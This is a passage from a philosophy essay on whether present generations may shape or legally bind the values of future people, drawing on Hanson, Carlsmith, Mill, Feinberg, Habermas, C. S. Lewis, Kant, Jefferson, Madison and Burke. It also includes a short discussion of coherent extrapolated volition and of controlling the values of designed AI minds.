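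Hanson could welcome changes in values that turn out well, but he has trouble explaining why we should expect them to, because he denies that reflection drives them. Carlsmith reads him as saying both that the Greeks would be horrified by us even on reflection and that we should follow their example by leaving our descendants alone. If we did, we should expect to be horrified by those descendants even once we fully understood them. "Remind me why that's good again?" Carlsmith asks. He thinks this prospect gives people who care about the future a reason to steer it.

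Carlsmith adds that steering needn't mean brainwashing anyone. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about something worthless, such as maximizing paperclips. You divert it towards a button that will create Bill, who cares about doing his duty. You haven't changed Sally's mind, because she never existed. But this example doesn't cover a case like Ada's, if she will exist regardless of how the loyalists raise their children. Carlsmith also says that steering needn't mean locking in our present opinions, since we would want to leave room for changes we would endorse on reflection. He is still uncomfortable with controlling what later people value, and he credits Hanson with noticing that discomfort.

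Carlsmith's argument has a gap that helps Hanson. Something other than reasoning can cause a change that reasoning would support. A man might stop smoking because the only shop that sold cigarettes closed, and then agree on reflection that he is better off. Similarly, wealth might have turned people against slavery even if Aristotle, after enough thought, would have rejected it too. Hanson's account of the causes therefore doesn't prove that the Greeks would be horrified. But it removes one reason to expect them to agree with us, and Hanson would have to supply another.

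### Hanson's best answer

Hanson would have a stronger argument if he defended restraint as a fair rule for every generation instead of treating our gratitude as evidence. Suppose there will be a hundred generations, each able to fix the values of all later ones. If they all use this power when they can, the last ninety-nine will live by the first generation's values, whereas if they all hold back, each will live by its own. Someone who didn't know which generation she belonged to would have a one in a hundred chance of being in the first, so she would have a strong reason to choose restraint, even if she didn't believe that values improve or that reflection changes them.

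This answer also makes sense of Hanson's complaint about moral arrogance. If a hundred generations have different moral outlooks, at most one outlook can be entirely correct, and any generation that sets the others' values is betting that it has the right one. But arrogance can't be the whole explanation, since the loyalists could be modest about what they know and still want Ada to love her brother.

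One problem with the rule is that the Greeks didn't agree to hold back in return for our doing the same, and as Carlsmith says, we don't know how hard they tried to shape us or how far they succeeded. Another is that someone choosing a rule for all generations would want exceptions. For example, she would let people prevent a society that tortured children, whatever that society thought of itself. But an exception for futures that almost any generation would find dreadful wouldn't cover Ada's, which has good hospitals and loyal friends. I think the fact that such a rule would still protect Ada is a better reason to leave her alone than any appeal to the Greeks' restraint, though it depends on the loyalists caring about fairness to other generations.

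Hanson might instead say that selection matters more than reflection. A custom that has survived competition between many cultures has passed a kind of test, even if nobody can explain why it works. One of his later *Overcoming Bias* posts is titled *Prefer Evolved To Folk Morality*. But on his own account of cultural drift, this selection has almost stopped, so the values of the next few generations won't have passed any such test. Selection therefore gives us no reason to defer to those generations in particular.

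### How far should a loyalist change her mind?

The case for deferring to later people depends heavily on how they arrive at their views. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a woman is 70% confident that adults have special duties to their siblings, and she learns that her great-grandchildren's generation will reject this. For simplicity, assume that exactly one of the two views is right.

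Of a hundred possible worlds that fit what she knew beforehand, her view is right in seventy and wrong in thirty. If later people's way of forming opinions leads them to the right answer 80% of the time, they will reject her view in fourteen of the seventy worlds where it is right and in twenty-four of the thirty where it is wrong. Her view is therefore right in fourteen of the thirty-eight worlds where they reject it, so learning that they reject it should lower her confidence from 70% to about 37%.

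In general, if p is her confidence beforehand and r is the chance that later people reach the right answer, her confidence after learning that they disagree with her should be

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r]

The table gives the results for several ways in which later people might form their opinions.

| How later people form their view | Worlds where they reject it and it is right | Worlds where they reject it and it is wrong | Her new confidence |
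|---|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time | 14 | 24 | 37% |
| At random | 35 | 15 | 70% |
| Either of the above, equally likely | 24.5 | 19.5 | 56% |
| Right 40% of the time | 42 | 12 | 78% |

If their opinions change at random, their disagreement isn't evidence against her view, and she should stay at 70%. If she thinks the reliable process and the random one are equally likely, she should end up at about 56%, slightly above the midpoint between 37% and 70%. She thought her view was probably right to begin with, so their disagreement makes the random process a little more likely. If later people are wrong more often than right, perhaps because somebody profits from misleading them, their disagreement should make her more confident.

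If someone is 70% confident in a moral view, later generations' disagreement should lead her to think it is probably wrong only if their process for reaching moral views is right more than 70% of the time, and so more reliable than she takes herself to be.

A steady trend in moral views can be as uninformative as a random one. Suppose someone is 70% confident that people have a duty of family loyalty, and that good pensions make people give up on that loyalty whether or not the duty exists. Later generations will then reject her view even if it is right, so their rejection shouldn't change her confidence. She needs to ask whether they would have kept the view if it had been right.

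How much the forecast should change her view therefore depends on why she expects later generations to disagree. If she extrapolated from pensions and shrinking families, it shouldn't change her view much, because she would have made the same forecast even if siblings do have special duties. The forecast is better evidence against such duties if she noticed that people who study families closely are changing their minds while everyone else's views stay the same.

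The number of people who disagree with her is weaker evidence than one might expect, because a billion great-grandchildren who picked up their opinion from the same few schools and films may have only one piece of evidence between them. Later generations may also disagree with each other. If one rejects her view and another, equally reliable, independently returns to it, the effects cancel and she is back at 70%.

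Even a 37% chance that she has a duty to her brother is a good reason to visit him in hospital, so she needn't give up on family loyalty. But it is a much weaker reason to force her great-grandchildren to visit their brothers.

### What would make a view right?

The calculation assumes that one of the answers is right, and philosophers disagree about what that means. Williams writes mainly for people who, like him, think there are objective moral truths. If there are, later generations might discover them, but only if they have some way to. The blog post *Deep Atheism, Existential Optimism, and the Fork in the Fragility of Value* summarizes Carlsmith's doubts about this. On the more popular version of moral realism, the truths lie entirely outside nature, and we guess at them using intuitions that nature happened to give us. More time wouldn't obviously improve our guesses, so the loyalist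 might have to stay at 70% even though there is a truth about siblings. On a more ambitious version, reason gives us access to moral truth. But then sufficiently intelligent beings should come to agree about morality, which Carlsmith finds implausible.

Later generations will have a clearer advantage on matters of fact, which account for much of what worries Williams. Americans slaughter about a hundred million pigs a year. If a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a person, and if killing is wrong in proportion to the victim's consciousness, this is morally comparable to killing a million people. We may never agree on whether the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, but our descendants could well know much more than we do about how conscious pigs are.

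A second possibility is that the right view, for the loyalist, is whatever she would endorse on reflection. The 80% in the calculation would then be the chance that later people's opinion matches the one she would reach after learning the facts and thinking well. Ada might reason extremely well from her own values and still match the loyalist's conclusions only half the time. In that case the loyalist should ignore Ada's opinion, though not any facts or arguments Ada could give her. On this view, deference makes less sense the more our descendants' starting values differ from ours, so it makes least sense towards the ones who worry us. Ada and the loyalist could also disagree without either having made a mistake, since each could be right by her own standard.

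There may also be neither moral truths nor any settled answer about what someone would endorse on reflection. One reader, commenting on *The possibility of an ongoing moral catastrophe*, a LessWrong post about Williams's argument, says that in a hundred years we may look back on today's society as a catastrophe, but that "there's no one true reference frame". If so, there is no fact for the loyalist to be 70% confident about, and she can't do the calculation. She has no reason to defer to Ada, because Ada hasn't found anything out, but she also can't accuse Ada of a moral mistake. They want different things, and they can compromise or one side can get its way.

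Some of Williams's possible catastrophes seem to remain even if there are no objective moral truths, though he suggests that denying such truths would eliminate them all. His worry applies to anyone who can be wrong about the facts, or about what follows from their own values. For example, someone who hates cruelty and buys pork because he believes that pigs feel nothing is making a serious mistake by his own standards if they do feel pain.

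### Deferring to reflection

If reflection makes a later opinion worth trusting, perhaps people could defer to reflection directly, regardless of when it happens. In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed something like this, called *coherent extrapolated volition*, as a goal for a very powerful AI. The AI would try to work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would then act on those wishes to the extent that people shared them.

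This proposal avoids Popper's objection because it gives no opinion extra weight for being later. If Ada's generation will give up on family loyalty only because pensions have made it unnecessary, the AI needn't follow, but if they will do so because of an argument that would also convince the loyalists, the AI could take account of that argument now. The proposal also includes Carlsmith's test, since it depends on what people would think of a change after reflection.

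But it doesn't tell us how that test would turn out. Suppose the Athenians had built such an AI. If Aristotle defended slavery only because he thought slaves couldn't reason, the AI would correct the error and he would favour freeing them. If he valued hierarchy for its own sake, he might still want slaves. The slaves would presumably still want their freedom, so the two sides' wishes would conflict, and the AI might leave slavery in place. If its makers had consulted only citizens, it might even have protected slavery. Someone has to decide before the reflection starts whose wishes count, and the Athenians would probably have decided badly.

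Even people whose values start out fairly close, like a loyal Ada and an indifferent one, might rarely come to agree. Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* (2024) asks "Who isn't a paperclipper?" If slightly wrong values could produce a future that is worthless to us, then other people's values, even our neighbours', may be wrong enough to do so. Someone's conclusions may also depend on which arguments she hears first, in which case there is no single answer to what she would want on reflection.

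Nobody can currently work out what people would value if they thought well, and anyone who tried would have to decide what counts as thinking well. People who value family loyalty, for example, might assume that anyone who thinks clearly about her life will call her mother more often. A less ambitious idea is the *long reflection*, in which humanity would take time to debate its values before doing anything irreversible.

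The loyalists could start by asking people who have lived both with and without a close family. Some grew up in close families and now rarely see their relatives, while others grew up with hardly any family and married into a large one. They know things that neither the loyalists nor Ada can learn from their own lives. They aren't a fair sample, since people who leave close families often have a reason to leave. But if most of them said that friends had fully replaced their brothers and sisters, the loyalists should take that more seriously than a forecast that everyone will think so in a hundred years.

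## Which ways of shaping later people's values are legitimate

Suppose the loyalists ask these people, think over the answers and still want to pass on family love. They will influence Ada's generation whatever they do, because they will raise the children whose children will raise Ada. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill called the existing generation "master both of the training and the entire circumstances of the generation to come". He thought it could make the next generation, taken as a whole, as good as itself and a little better. Mill saw this as a reason to leave adults alone. He argued that society has a person's whole childhood to make her sensible, so it can blame only itself if she turns out foolish, and it doesn't also need the power to run her private life.

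Mill's boundary between training children and commanding adults doesn't settle much here, because the loyalists could do all their work on Ada before she grows up, or even before her conception. But two of his reasons for leaving adults alone also apply to her. He thought a majority that interferes in private life usually gets it wrong, because it acts on its own distaste and hardly considers the people it is correcting. He also warned against the logic of persecutors, who claim that they may persecute others because they are right, but that others may not persecute them. The loyalists would resent a great-grandmother who had tried to make them incapable of doubting her religion, and she might have been as sure of it as they are of family love.

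They can't stay neutral by leaving Ada nothing, either. *Preserving value in the face of climate change* (Westeren, 2025) discusses the philosopher Mark Sagoff's suggestion that people who have never seen a wild river may come to think of a gondola ride down an artificial one as a wilderness experience. In *Temporal Imperialism*, published by GreenBiz, Allenby, an environmental executive at AT&T, applies the title phrase to today's environmental elites' efforts to impose their views on the future. He thinks such influence is unavoidable and in many ways perhaps desirable, and recommends that we widen later people's choices and admit what we are doing. The advice is sensible but hard to apply, because Allenby counts attempts to stabilize the climate among his examples, although a farmer in 2150 would probably have more choices with a stable climate.

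The loyalists can compare the means they might use by asking, for each, whether the recipient could later examine the value and reject it, whether anyone exists whom they could wrong, and whether anyone could undo the effect.

| Means | Can she examine and reject the value? | Does someone exist who could be wronged? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example and argument | Usually, because she can ask for the reasons | Yes | Usually, by changing her mind |
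| Schooling | Later, if she has learned how | Yes | Partly |
| Choosing who will exist | As easily as anyone else | Not when they choose | Not the choice itself, though she may change her values |
| Genetic alteration | Depends on the trait | An embryo at most, but a person later | Rarely |
| Designing a mind | Only if the designers leave her able to | Not when they choose the design | Perhaps, but the designers may control how |

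### Example, argument and schooling

A loyalist can legitimately set an example by taking her children to see their grandmother every Sunday, and give her reasons when they ask why they have to go. If she tells her daughter that relatives stand by you when friends don't, the daughter can look around and see whether it's true. Lying, for instance by inventing friends who betrayed her, would make that harder for the daughter to judge. Young children will copy their mother before they can assess anything, and Mill noted that received opinion has most authority over those least able to judge for themselves. But a daughter who went along with the Sunday visits as a small child can still argue about them when she is fifteen.

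Schooling raises a harder problem, because a child who learns about only one way of life may never become able to question it. In 1980 the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a *right to an open future*. *The child's right to an open future* (2013) explains that this is a *right in trust*, which children have but can't yet exercise. Adults can violate such a right in advance by closing off choices the child would otherwise have had as an adult.

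In *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, Bandman (2001) treats the American case *Wisconsin v. Yoder* as a test of this right. The court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about fourteen, and train them for farming and trades. In Bandman's view, this denied a fifteen-year-old named Barbara the right to choose her own education. An Amish girl with eight years of schooling can still leave her community at twenty, but she will find it hard to become a doctor.

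The usual reply is that no upbringing is neutral. Four more years among teenagers with cars and televisions would make some of these children less likely to want an Amish life, and someone who joins the Amish at twenty-five has still missed an Amish childhood. Feinberg answered that adults should strengthen the tendencies a child already shows. This standard doesn't come entirely from the parents, since children differ from birth in what they enjoy. But it stops working if parents also choose the genes that influence those tendencies.

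Giving a child an open future can't mean giving her as many options as possible, because every hour she spends on the violin is an hour she doesn't spend learning to swim. The idea of an open future might even favour those who want to raise children to be loyal to their family. Someone who grows up close to her brother can drift away from him later, but someone who barely knew him as a child can't share a childhood with him at forty. By that measure, a close family leaves more open than a distant one. This holds only if the child can really leave, and some close families make that very hard by reproaching anyone who moves away for years afterwards.

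In *No right to an open future*, Millum denies that there is any compelling argument for a distinctive right of this kind. He thinks that where claims made in its name are justified, they follow from the child's interests or from other uncontroversial rights. This seems correct about the Amish girl, since being unable to earn a living away from the farm could be bad for her on almost any theory of welfare. It is less convincing about Ada. On a desire theory, she does equally well whether or not she grows up loyal, so her interests give no reason to object even to an upbringing that leaves her unable to question loyalty. Anyone who objects must appeal to something like Feinberg's right, or to a list of objective goods that includes thinking for oneself.

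### Choosing who will exist

Parents could also influence later values by choosing which people come into existence. Suppose a clinic could tell which of two embryos would become the more affectionate person. If a loyalist couple chose that embryo and the clinic discarded the other, they wouldn't have changed anyone's character, because their child would have been affectionate anyway.

This choice raises the *non-identity problem*, which Parfit made famous. If your parents had conceived a month later, a different egg and sperm would have met, and they would have had a different child. Large policies affect whom people meet and when they have children, so after a century almost everyone alive will be someone who would not otherwise have been born. Suppose a policy leaves these people with polluted rivers but lives worth living. They can't complain that it made them worse off, since without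 it they would never have existed. The policy seems to harm nobody, yet most people think there is something wrong with it.

Feinberg allowed one kind of complaint. In a passage quoted in *When is Birth Unfair to the Child?*, he says that people wrong a child if they bring her into the world without "certain very minimal conditions of wellbeing". He takes this to mean that they must not doom her future interests to total defeat. This complaint applies to a life of unrelieved agony but not to Ada's, whether she is loyal or indifferent.

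Westeren looks for a broader complaint that future people could make against us by attaching rights to roles rather than to particular people. We don't know who will live by the river in 2150, but we know that somebody will, and that she will need clean water. Even if she can't say we made her worse off, she can object that we knew someone like her would come along. Westeren draws on the philosopher Rahul Kumar, who asks what anyone in a given position could reasonably expect of us, and on Caspar Hare, who argues that we have reason to want whoever fills a future role to do well.

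The reply works for rivers because anyone who lives there will want clean water, but it helps less with values. A loyal occupant of Ada's role would want the loyalists to have encouraged loyalty, and an indifferent one would be glad they hadn't. Westeren lets a role include a specified conception of the good, but then the loyalists' choice of values would only determine which role is filled and which is left empty. His account can protect the interests that the roles share, such as being able to think for oneself and live by one's conclusions.

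In Carlsmith's boulder case, somebody diverts a boulder so that it creates dutiful Bill instead of paperclip-loving Sally. This is purely a choice about who exists. Neither of them has a complaint, since Sally never exists and Bill will presumably be glad. The boulder's original direction doesn't seem to matter either. If it had been heading for Bill and somebody had let it roll, that person would also have settled which of them would exist.

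Someone other than Sally or Bill could still object. Suppose one committee, without brainwashing anybody, steers every boulder for a century and sends them all to Bill's button. Other people alive at the time also have to live in the resulting society, and the committee has left them no say in what it will be like. And if duty matters less than the committee thought, there may be nobody left who is inclined to notice. Neither objection has much force against a couple who steer one boulder while their neighbours steer others elsewhere. Both are mostly objections to monopoly, and they would weaken if many people with different values did the steering.

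The loyalists will also partly determine which great-grandchildren they have, even if they never use a fertility clinic. If a family stays in one town so that cousins can grow up together, its members will marry different people, and so have different children, than if the family scatters. The Ada who would have grown up indifferent and the Ada who grows up loyal may well be different women, in which case neither can say that the loyalists changed her. That doesn't excuse the means they use. Whoever Ada turns out to be, if the loyalists make her loyal by frightening their own children into obedience, they wrong those children.

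### Genetic alteration

Someone whose parents altered her genes as an embryo may have a complaint that the affectionate sister lacks. If the change was small enough that she would still have existed without it, she can say she would have been different. Opponents of genetic engineering often appeal to Feinberg's right to an open future, but *Feinberg, Mills, and the child's right to an open future* notes that they disagree widely about how genetic choices threaten it. An alteration that improved a child's memory would presumably give her more options.

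Jürgen Habermas, in *The Debate on the Ethical Self-Understanding of the Species* (2003), has a different objection, which concerns parents who alter an embryo to suit their own preferences. He accepts that parents have always raised children according to their hopes for them. But upbringing works through communication, and the adults have reasons for what they demand, even if the child is too young to grasp them. As an adolescent, she can ask for those reasons, reject them and look critically at how her parents formed her. Habermas thinks people can work their way out even of neurotic fixations this way. In his view, she can never respond like this to a demand her parents made by altering her genes.

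Habermas adds that the relationship between designer and designed can never become equal. Children usually outgrow their social dependence on their parents, but a designed person can't change places with her designer. He thinks morality and law rely on people recognizing one another as equals, without this kind of irreversible dependence. A democratic vote wouldn't solve the problem. If the law required particular enhancements, it would invade citizens' private lives, and if it only permitted them, the parents would still be responsible for what they chose.

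Defenders of parental choice reply that the effects of schooling can be just as lasting. They argue that if parents may hire tutors, send children to training camps and even give them growth hormones to add a few inches, they should also be allowed to alter genes for the same purpose. A woman who spent her childhood at the piano can't get those years back. A man who left a strict church at thirty may still feel guilty every Sunday at sixty, though he has examined the guilt many times and thinks it baseless. And someone with genes edited for perfect pitch can still refuse to become a musician. Habermas concedes that it makes no fundamental difference to a gifted child whether her parents pursued their ambitions for her through her genes or her upbringing, so long as she makes those ambitions her own. He worries about children who don't, and he can't rule out that there will be some.

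Habermas says that his point doesn't depend on how much genes can determine. He thinks a person could come to see herself differently just from learning that she was designed. Wienmeister (2022), in *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas*, argues that recent critics mistake this for a belief that genes determine people's lives because they read him as making a claim about empirical conditions and about means and ends. But Habermas also asks why people shouldn't get used to having been designed and say "so what?", which is a good question to put to his own argument. Many people learn that their parents conceived them to save a marriage or to provide an heir, and still regard their lives as their own.

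Irreversibility can't be the only thing wrong with editing a child's values, because Habermas permits doctors to alter embryos to prevent grave disease, which is just as one-sided and permanent. He allows this because doctors may presume that the future person would consent to avoiding an extreme evil that practically everyone would reject. Without the limit to extreme evils, parents could presume consent to almost anything that shapes values, since a girl edited to adore her brother would very likely thank them for it. If Ada's generation would be content without family ties, the loyalists can't claim that practically everyone would reject such a life, so Habermas's test forbids them to edit Ada.

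Presumed consent also accounts for schooling better than the contrast between words and genes does. Nearly any child would presumably agree to learn to read, but we can't presume that children would agree to a school that trains them never to doubt their relatives, even if the teachers use only words. Someone whose genes were changed to give her a slight fondness for company, but who was fully able to question it, would be freer than that school's graduates.

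### One generation's power over the rest

Habermas quotes the philosopher Hans Jonas, who feared that the power of people living today would become "the future bondage of the living to the dead". C. S. Lewis had made much the same argument in his 1943 lectures, published as *The Abolition of Man*. He said that humanity's so-called power over nature is always the power of some people over others. With contraception, for example, people already alive could decide who exists in every later generation and, through selective breeding, what those people are like.

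Lewis argued that each generation has some power over its successors and limits the power of its predecessors by rebelling against tradition and altering what it inherited. He then supposed that one age had thrown off tradition and acquired the technique to make its descendants whatever it pleased. That age would dominate all the others. Its descendants would have better machines but be weaker than their ancestors, who would already have decided how the machines would be used. The last people would have the least power, because they would have few successors to influence and the most planning imposed on them. Even in the dominant age, only a small minority would do the planning, so a few hundred people would rule billions.

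Lewis thought two things had prevented this until now. The first was incompetence. He noted with relief how little educational planners had achieved, from Plato's state nursery to Locke's recommendation that boys wear leaky shoes, which he credited to stubborn mothers, nurses and children. This usefully corrects Mill's confidence that each generation is master of the next. The second was that teachers lived under the same morality they taught, and passed on what they had received, like old birds teaching young ones to fly. Lewis's future planners, whom he called Conditioners, would instead choose which conscience to produce. They couldn't consult their sense of duty, because they would also be deciding whether people should have one, so they would end up following whichever impulse was strongest.

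Lewis's argument about power is much better than his argument about motives. A doctor who knows how pain works, and can switch it off, still has a reason to avoid it. A Conditioner could likewise understand how people come to believe in duty and still believe in it herself. The loyalists are a more likely case than the one Lewis imagined. They would sincerely think family love good, as he did, and would want Ada to have what they received from their own parents. If they also had the irresistible technique he imagined, their sincerity wouldn't reduce their power over Ada's generation, and it might make them less willing to stop.

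Lewis accepted that people who live by a tradition can reform it by showing that one of its rules conflicts with something the tradition treats as more fundamental. Ada could do this by arguing that loyalty was always owed to whoever stood by you. But a perfect Conditioner would take away her ability or her wish to make that argument. So by Lewis's own standard, even loyalists who wanted only to preserve the tradition would damage it if they made it impossible to reform.

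### Hanson on "value totalitarianism"

People who design an artificial mind might come closest to having the power Lewis feared. Hanson argued that the problem was an old one in a short reply to Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's article on the dangers of advanced AI, reproduced in *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"*. Power and values now change faster than they used to, while people live at least as long. Older generations therefore see more of their younger and more powerful successors, and dislike more of what they see. Hanson thought it made little difference whether those successors were machines.

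Parents have always tried to imprint their values on their children, with modest success. Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted far more certainty. They preferred an AI with a transparent design and clearly defined goals, and wanted progress to slow down until somebody knew how to build one whose goals would be desirable and stay that way. Hanson compared this to political totalitarianism, in which a central power gives up economic growth to control institutions in detail and prevent unwanted political change. Hanson's "value totalitarians" would control everything that affects values, and give up growth in our capacities until they were sure of that control.

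He doubted that it could work, because transparent AI would have to be among the earliest and most efficient, and either every team would have to agree to use good values or the first to succeed would have to use them and then stop all the others. He was also wary of the concentration of power this would require. He pointed out that although we teach children values, we are revolted by the idea of children so committed to a teaching that they can no longer question it. Still, he admitted that value totalitarianism deserved consideration.

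The post's author replied briefly on behalf of Muehlhauser and Salamon, but warned that they would have put it differently. The author argued that calling a computer virus our descendant wouldn't oblige us to treat it like a child, so Hanson needs to show that AIs resemble descendants in the ways that matter. Suppose, too, that one method of building AI would produce a system friendly to humans and another would produce an unfriendly one. If using the first method brainwashes an AI into friendliness, using the second brainwashes it into hostility. The unfriendly system is probably much easier to build, but the author denied that this makes a moral difference, or that builders escape responsibility by choosing not to look at what they are building.

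Like the boulder example, this is a good answer to the charge of brainwashing, but it doesn't answer Hanson's worry about power. A team that decides which minds may exist, and prevents every other team from building different ones, is in the same position as the committee that steered every boulder. Its defenders would have to argue that the alternative is worse. One commenter on the post does, observing that generations have rarely had both the ability and the desire to exterminate their ancestors, and that value totalitarianism would presumably be more popular if they had.

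That argument can justify only a limited kind of control. Carlsmith imagines Bob, who likes to murder, and says that liberal tolerance never required anyone to let him have his way. People can agree to stop Bob without agreeing on what he should care about instead. Similarly, they could refuse to build a mind that would kill them and still leave it free to be indifferent to its relatives. Preventing harm is harder to separate from choosing values if the mind is so powerful that no law could restrain it, since its designers would then have to rely on its values. Carlsmith thinks Hanson assumes too readily that laws and social incentives would still protect humans if AIs held most of the hard power. Even so, designers who needed to be certain that a mind wouldn't murder anyone would have no similar reason to decide its opinions about family.

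### Holding later people's freedom in trust

Westeren applies Feinberg's rights in trust to everyone who will live after us. Parents don't know what their child will value, so they protect her freedom until she can use it. Westeren thinks we are in the same position toward later generations. We can violate their autonomy either by leaving them too little to live by their values or by improperly shaping those values.

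Besides having their basic needs met, later people need options that make a real difference to their lives and are varied enough to suit people with different ideas of a good life. Westeren borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a man who falls into a pit and has plenty of food, but can only choose things like when to sleep and whether to scratch his left ear. Westeren says that when we decide what to preserve for later people, we should steer them as little as possible towards what we happen to value now, and avoid deliberately trying to determine what they will think good.

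Under Westeren's *Trusteeship Principle*, we should make the generation with the least autonomy as well off in autonomy as possible, unless the present generation would lose too much of its own. The present generation, as trustee, decides how much is too much, which gives it a conflict of interest. Because later people can't vote, Westeren suggests that somebody should represent them with more than advisory powers.

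Sagoff, by contrast, argues that since we shape later people's preferences whatever we do, we should make sure they prefer what is actually better, such as forests to strip mines. Westeren replies that influence comes in degrees. A generation that leaves many different things behind determines the range of things its successors may come to love, but not which ones they will. That seems enough to answer Sagoff's claim that we might as well decide what later people prefer. Trusteeship still isn't neutral, because autonomy is itself a value that some later people may reject. A future sect that wanted its children never to hear of any other way of life would find the options we left unwelcome. But its adult members could ignore those options, whereas people who had inherited only the sect's way of life couldn't easily invent the others.

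The ban on deliberately determining later people's values is the hardest part of the theory to apply. Westeren allows us to build a society that is just by our own standards and celebrates the virtues we admire, provided we leave our successors democratic institutions and other ways to reverse what we did. Yet loyalists who raise Ada to be close to her brother are trying to influence her idea of a good life, and it would be absurd to forbid that. The theory is more plausible if it forbids them only from making it impossible for her to conclude otherwise.

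As trustees in this sense, the loyalists can do more than hold back. They can keep up the old family ties so that Ada has a chance to try them. If every family gave those ties up, she could only read about them in novels, but if some loyalist families still visited their grandmothers and quarrelled at weddings, she could marry into one and find out what it was like.

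## Laws and endowments that bind later generations

If the loyalists thought example and argument were too uncertain, they could write family loyalty into law, or leave their money to a fund that pays only for what they value. People used law this way long before anyone could edit genes or design minds. A law can stay in force after every voter who supported it has died, and its makers don't have to convince the people who later obey it.

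In *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), Immanuel Kant asked whether a church council could bind itself by oath to an unalterable creed, and so keep permanent guardianship over its members and the people. He answered that such a contract is "null and void", even if the ruler, parliaments and solemn treaties confirm it, because it would stop later generations from adding to their knowledge and correcting their errors. His test for any law is whether a people could impose it on itself. Kant thought a man could postpone his own enlightenment for a while, but could not renounce it for himself or his descendants.

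Kant accepts creeds, and even lets a church require its pastor to preach one, since the pastor took the job on that condition. But the pastor must be free to publish his criticisms as a scholar. A people may also adopt a religious order for a short, definite period, provided that everyone can criticize it until enough scholars agree on a reform to put to the ruler. Kant therefore objects to the oath because it blocks correction. A ban on questioning a rule blocks correction from the start, but a rule can last for any length of time without doing so if each generation examines it and decides to keep it.

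Kant's argument has two weak points. He assumes that later ages will progress if nobody stops them, but someone who expects values to drift could reply that an oath also prevents changes for the worse. Kant also says little about how criticism leads to change. He praises Frederick the Great for telling his subjects to argue as much as they liked, but obey. Ada could be free to publish essays against a mistaken family-loyalty law, but the law would stay in force if nobody had the power to repeal it.

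### Jefferson's nineteen years

In September 1789, Thomas Jefferson wrote from Paris to ask James Madison whether one generation has a right to bind another (*Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*). He believed that nobody had raised the question before, although Sloan (1993), in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, notes that much of the letter was commonplace. Jefferson took it as self-evident that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living. A usufruct is a right to use property without damaging it, so each generation may use the earth during its lifetime, and the dead have no rights over it. He thought that even the power to repeal inherited laws wasn't enough to protect the living generation's right.

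Jefferson imagines a generation whose members are all born on the same day, come of age at 21 and die at 55. At 21 they may borrow what they can repay in 34 years, and at 54 only what they can repay in one. If they could borrow more, they might spend the income from the land for several generations ahead, and the land would then belong to the dead. A son who inherits land must pay his father's debts only because his society's laws make that a condition of inheriting. Jefferson compares two generations to two independent nations, with no higher authority over them to impose such a condition.

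People in a real society die every day, so Jefferson looked for the date by which most of the adults who made a decision would be dead. He used the French naturalist Buffon's table of 23,994 deaths to imagine a society in which that many people are born each year and die at the ages in the table. It would always contain 348,417 people over 21, and half of them would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. Jefferson rounded this to 19 years and concluded that every debt, law and constitution should lapse after that. He called enforcing one for longer "an act of force, and not of right".

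Jefferson imagines that Louis XV's generation had borrowed money from lenders in Genoa and spent it all on food and drink, promising to pay no interest for 19 years and then 12⅝% a year forever. That is roughly what a 5% loan would cost if the unpaid interest compounded for 19 years, so the lenders would lose nothing by waiting. He thinks the next generation of French people would owe Genoa nothing.

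Jefferson's figure of 19 years follows less directly from his premise than the arithmetic suggests. Someone who turns 21 the day after a law passes will live under it for 19 years without having had a say. Few laws also have unanimous support to begin with. If 60% of adults back a law, and they die at a steady rate that matches Jefferson's figure, its surviving supporters will be a minority of all adults after about six years. New adults may support the law too, but Jefferson doesn't allow anyone to assume that they do.

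Jefferson argued that later generations' power to repeal laws they dislike is "not an equivalent" to giving laws an expiry date, because factions take over public councils, bribes corrupt them, and representation is unequal. A bad law can survive for years against the wishes of most people. An expiry date would end it unless somebody acted to keep it.

### Madison's reply

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790), Madison pointed out that the same obstacles would make laws hard to renew. If property laws lapsed every 19 years, the people who gained from them would fight those who hoped to gain from new ones. Property would lose value as the expiry date approached, and if the legislature failed to agree on new laws in time, no one would have any to rely on. He also feared that a constitution with an expiry date would never gain the respect that comes with age, and might leave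 the country without a government between one constitution and the next.

Madison had a more basic objection about debts. He argued that if nature gives the earth to the living, it gives them only the earth in its natural state. Earlier generations drained the fields and built the harbours, and people who benefit from these improvements take on an obligation in return. Some debts mainly benefit people not yet born, such as a loan to fight off an invader whose rule would have lasted for generations. Madison's condition was that a generation must not pass on more debt than the benefits it passes on can justify.

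Madison's rule is better than a fixed term because it would cancel the Genoese loan but not a loan for a sea wall. Britain's debt for compensating slave owners would have lapsed in the 1850s under Jefferson's rule, while under Madison's, whether later Britons owed it depends on how much they gained from abolition. But Madison's rule assumes that the two generations agree on what counts as a benefit. If the loyalists borrowed to build a hall for family reunions in every town, they would think they had left Ada a valuable gift, but she would see unused buildings with debt still owed on them.

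Madison finally appealed to *tacit consent*, the idea that people accept a law if they don't object to it. He argued that even majority rule would lose its authority without tacit consent. A majority may bind a minority only because everyone once agreed to that arrangement, so each newcomer would otherwise have to agree to it expressly.

Tacit consent is plausible for ordinary laws but much less so for laws that are hard to repeal, because silence suggests agreement only when speaking up might have changed something. If repeal takes three-quarters of the vote, a law may survive because people accept it or because 70% voted to repeal it and fell short.

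### A partnership with the dead

Unlike Jefferson, Edmund Burke did not think of a society's generations as separate. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), he agreed that society is a contract, but described it as a partnership in science, art and virtue. Because these take many generations to develop, he argued, the partners include the dead and the unborn. The living may therefore dissolve the partnership only under extreme necessity, and not whenever they like, as partners in the pepper and coffee trade can.

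Thomas Paine replied in *Rights of Man* (1791) that no parliament or generation could have the power to bind posterity for ever, as Parliament had tried to do in 1689 when it pledged the loyalty of the English people and their descendants to William and Mary. He condemned "the vanity and presumption of governing beyond the grave" and argued that people can't own other people, so one generation can't own those that follow.

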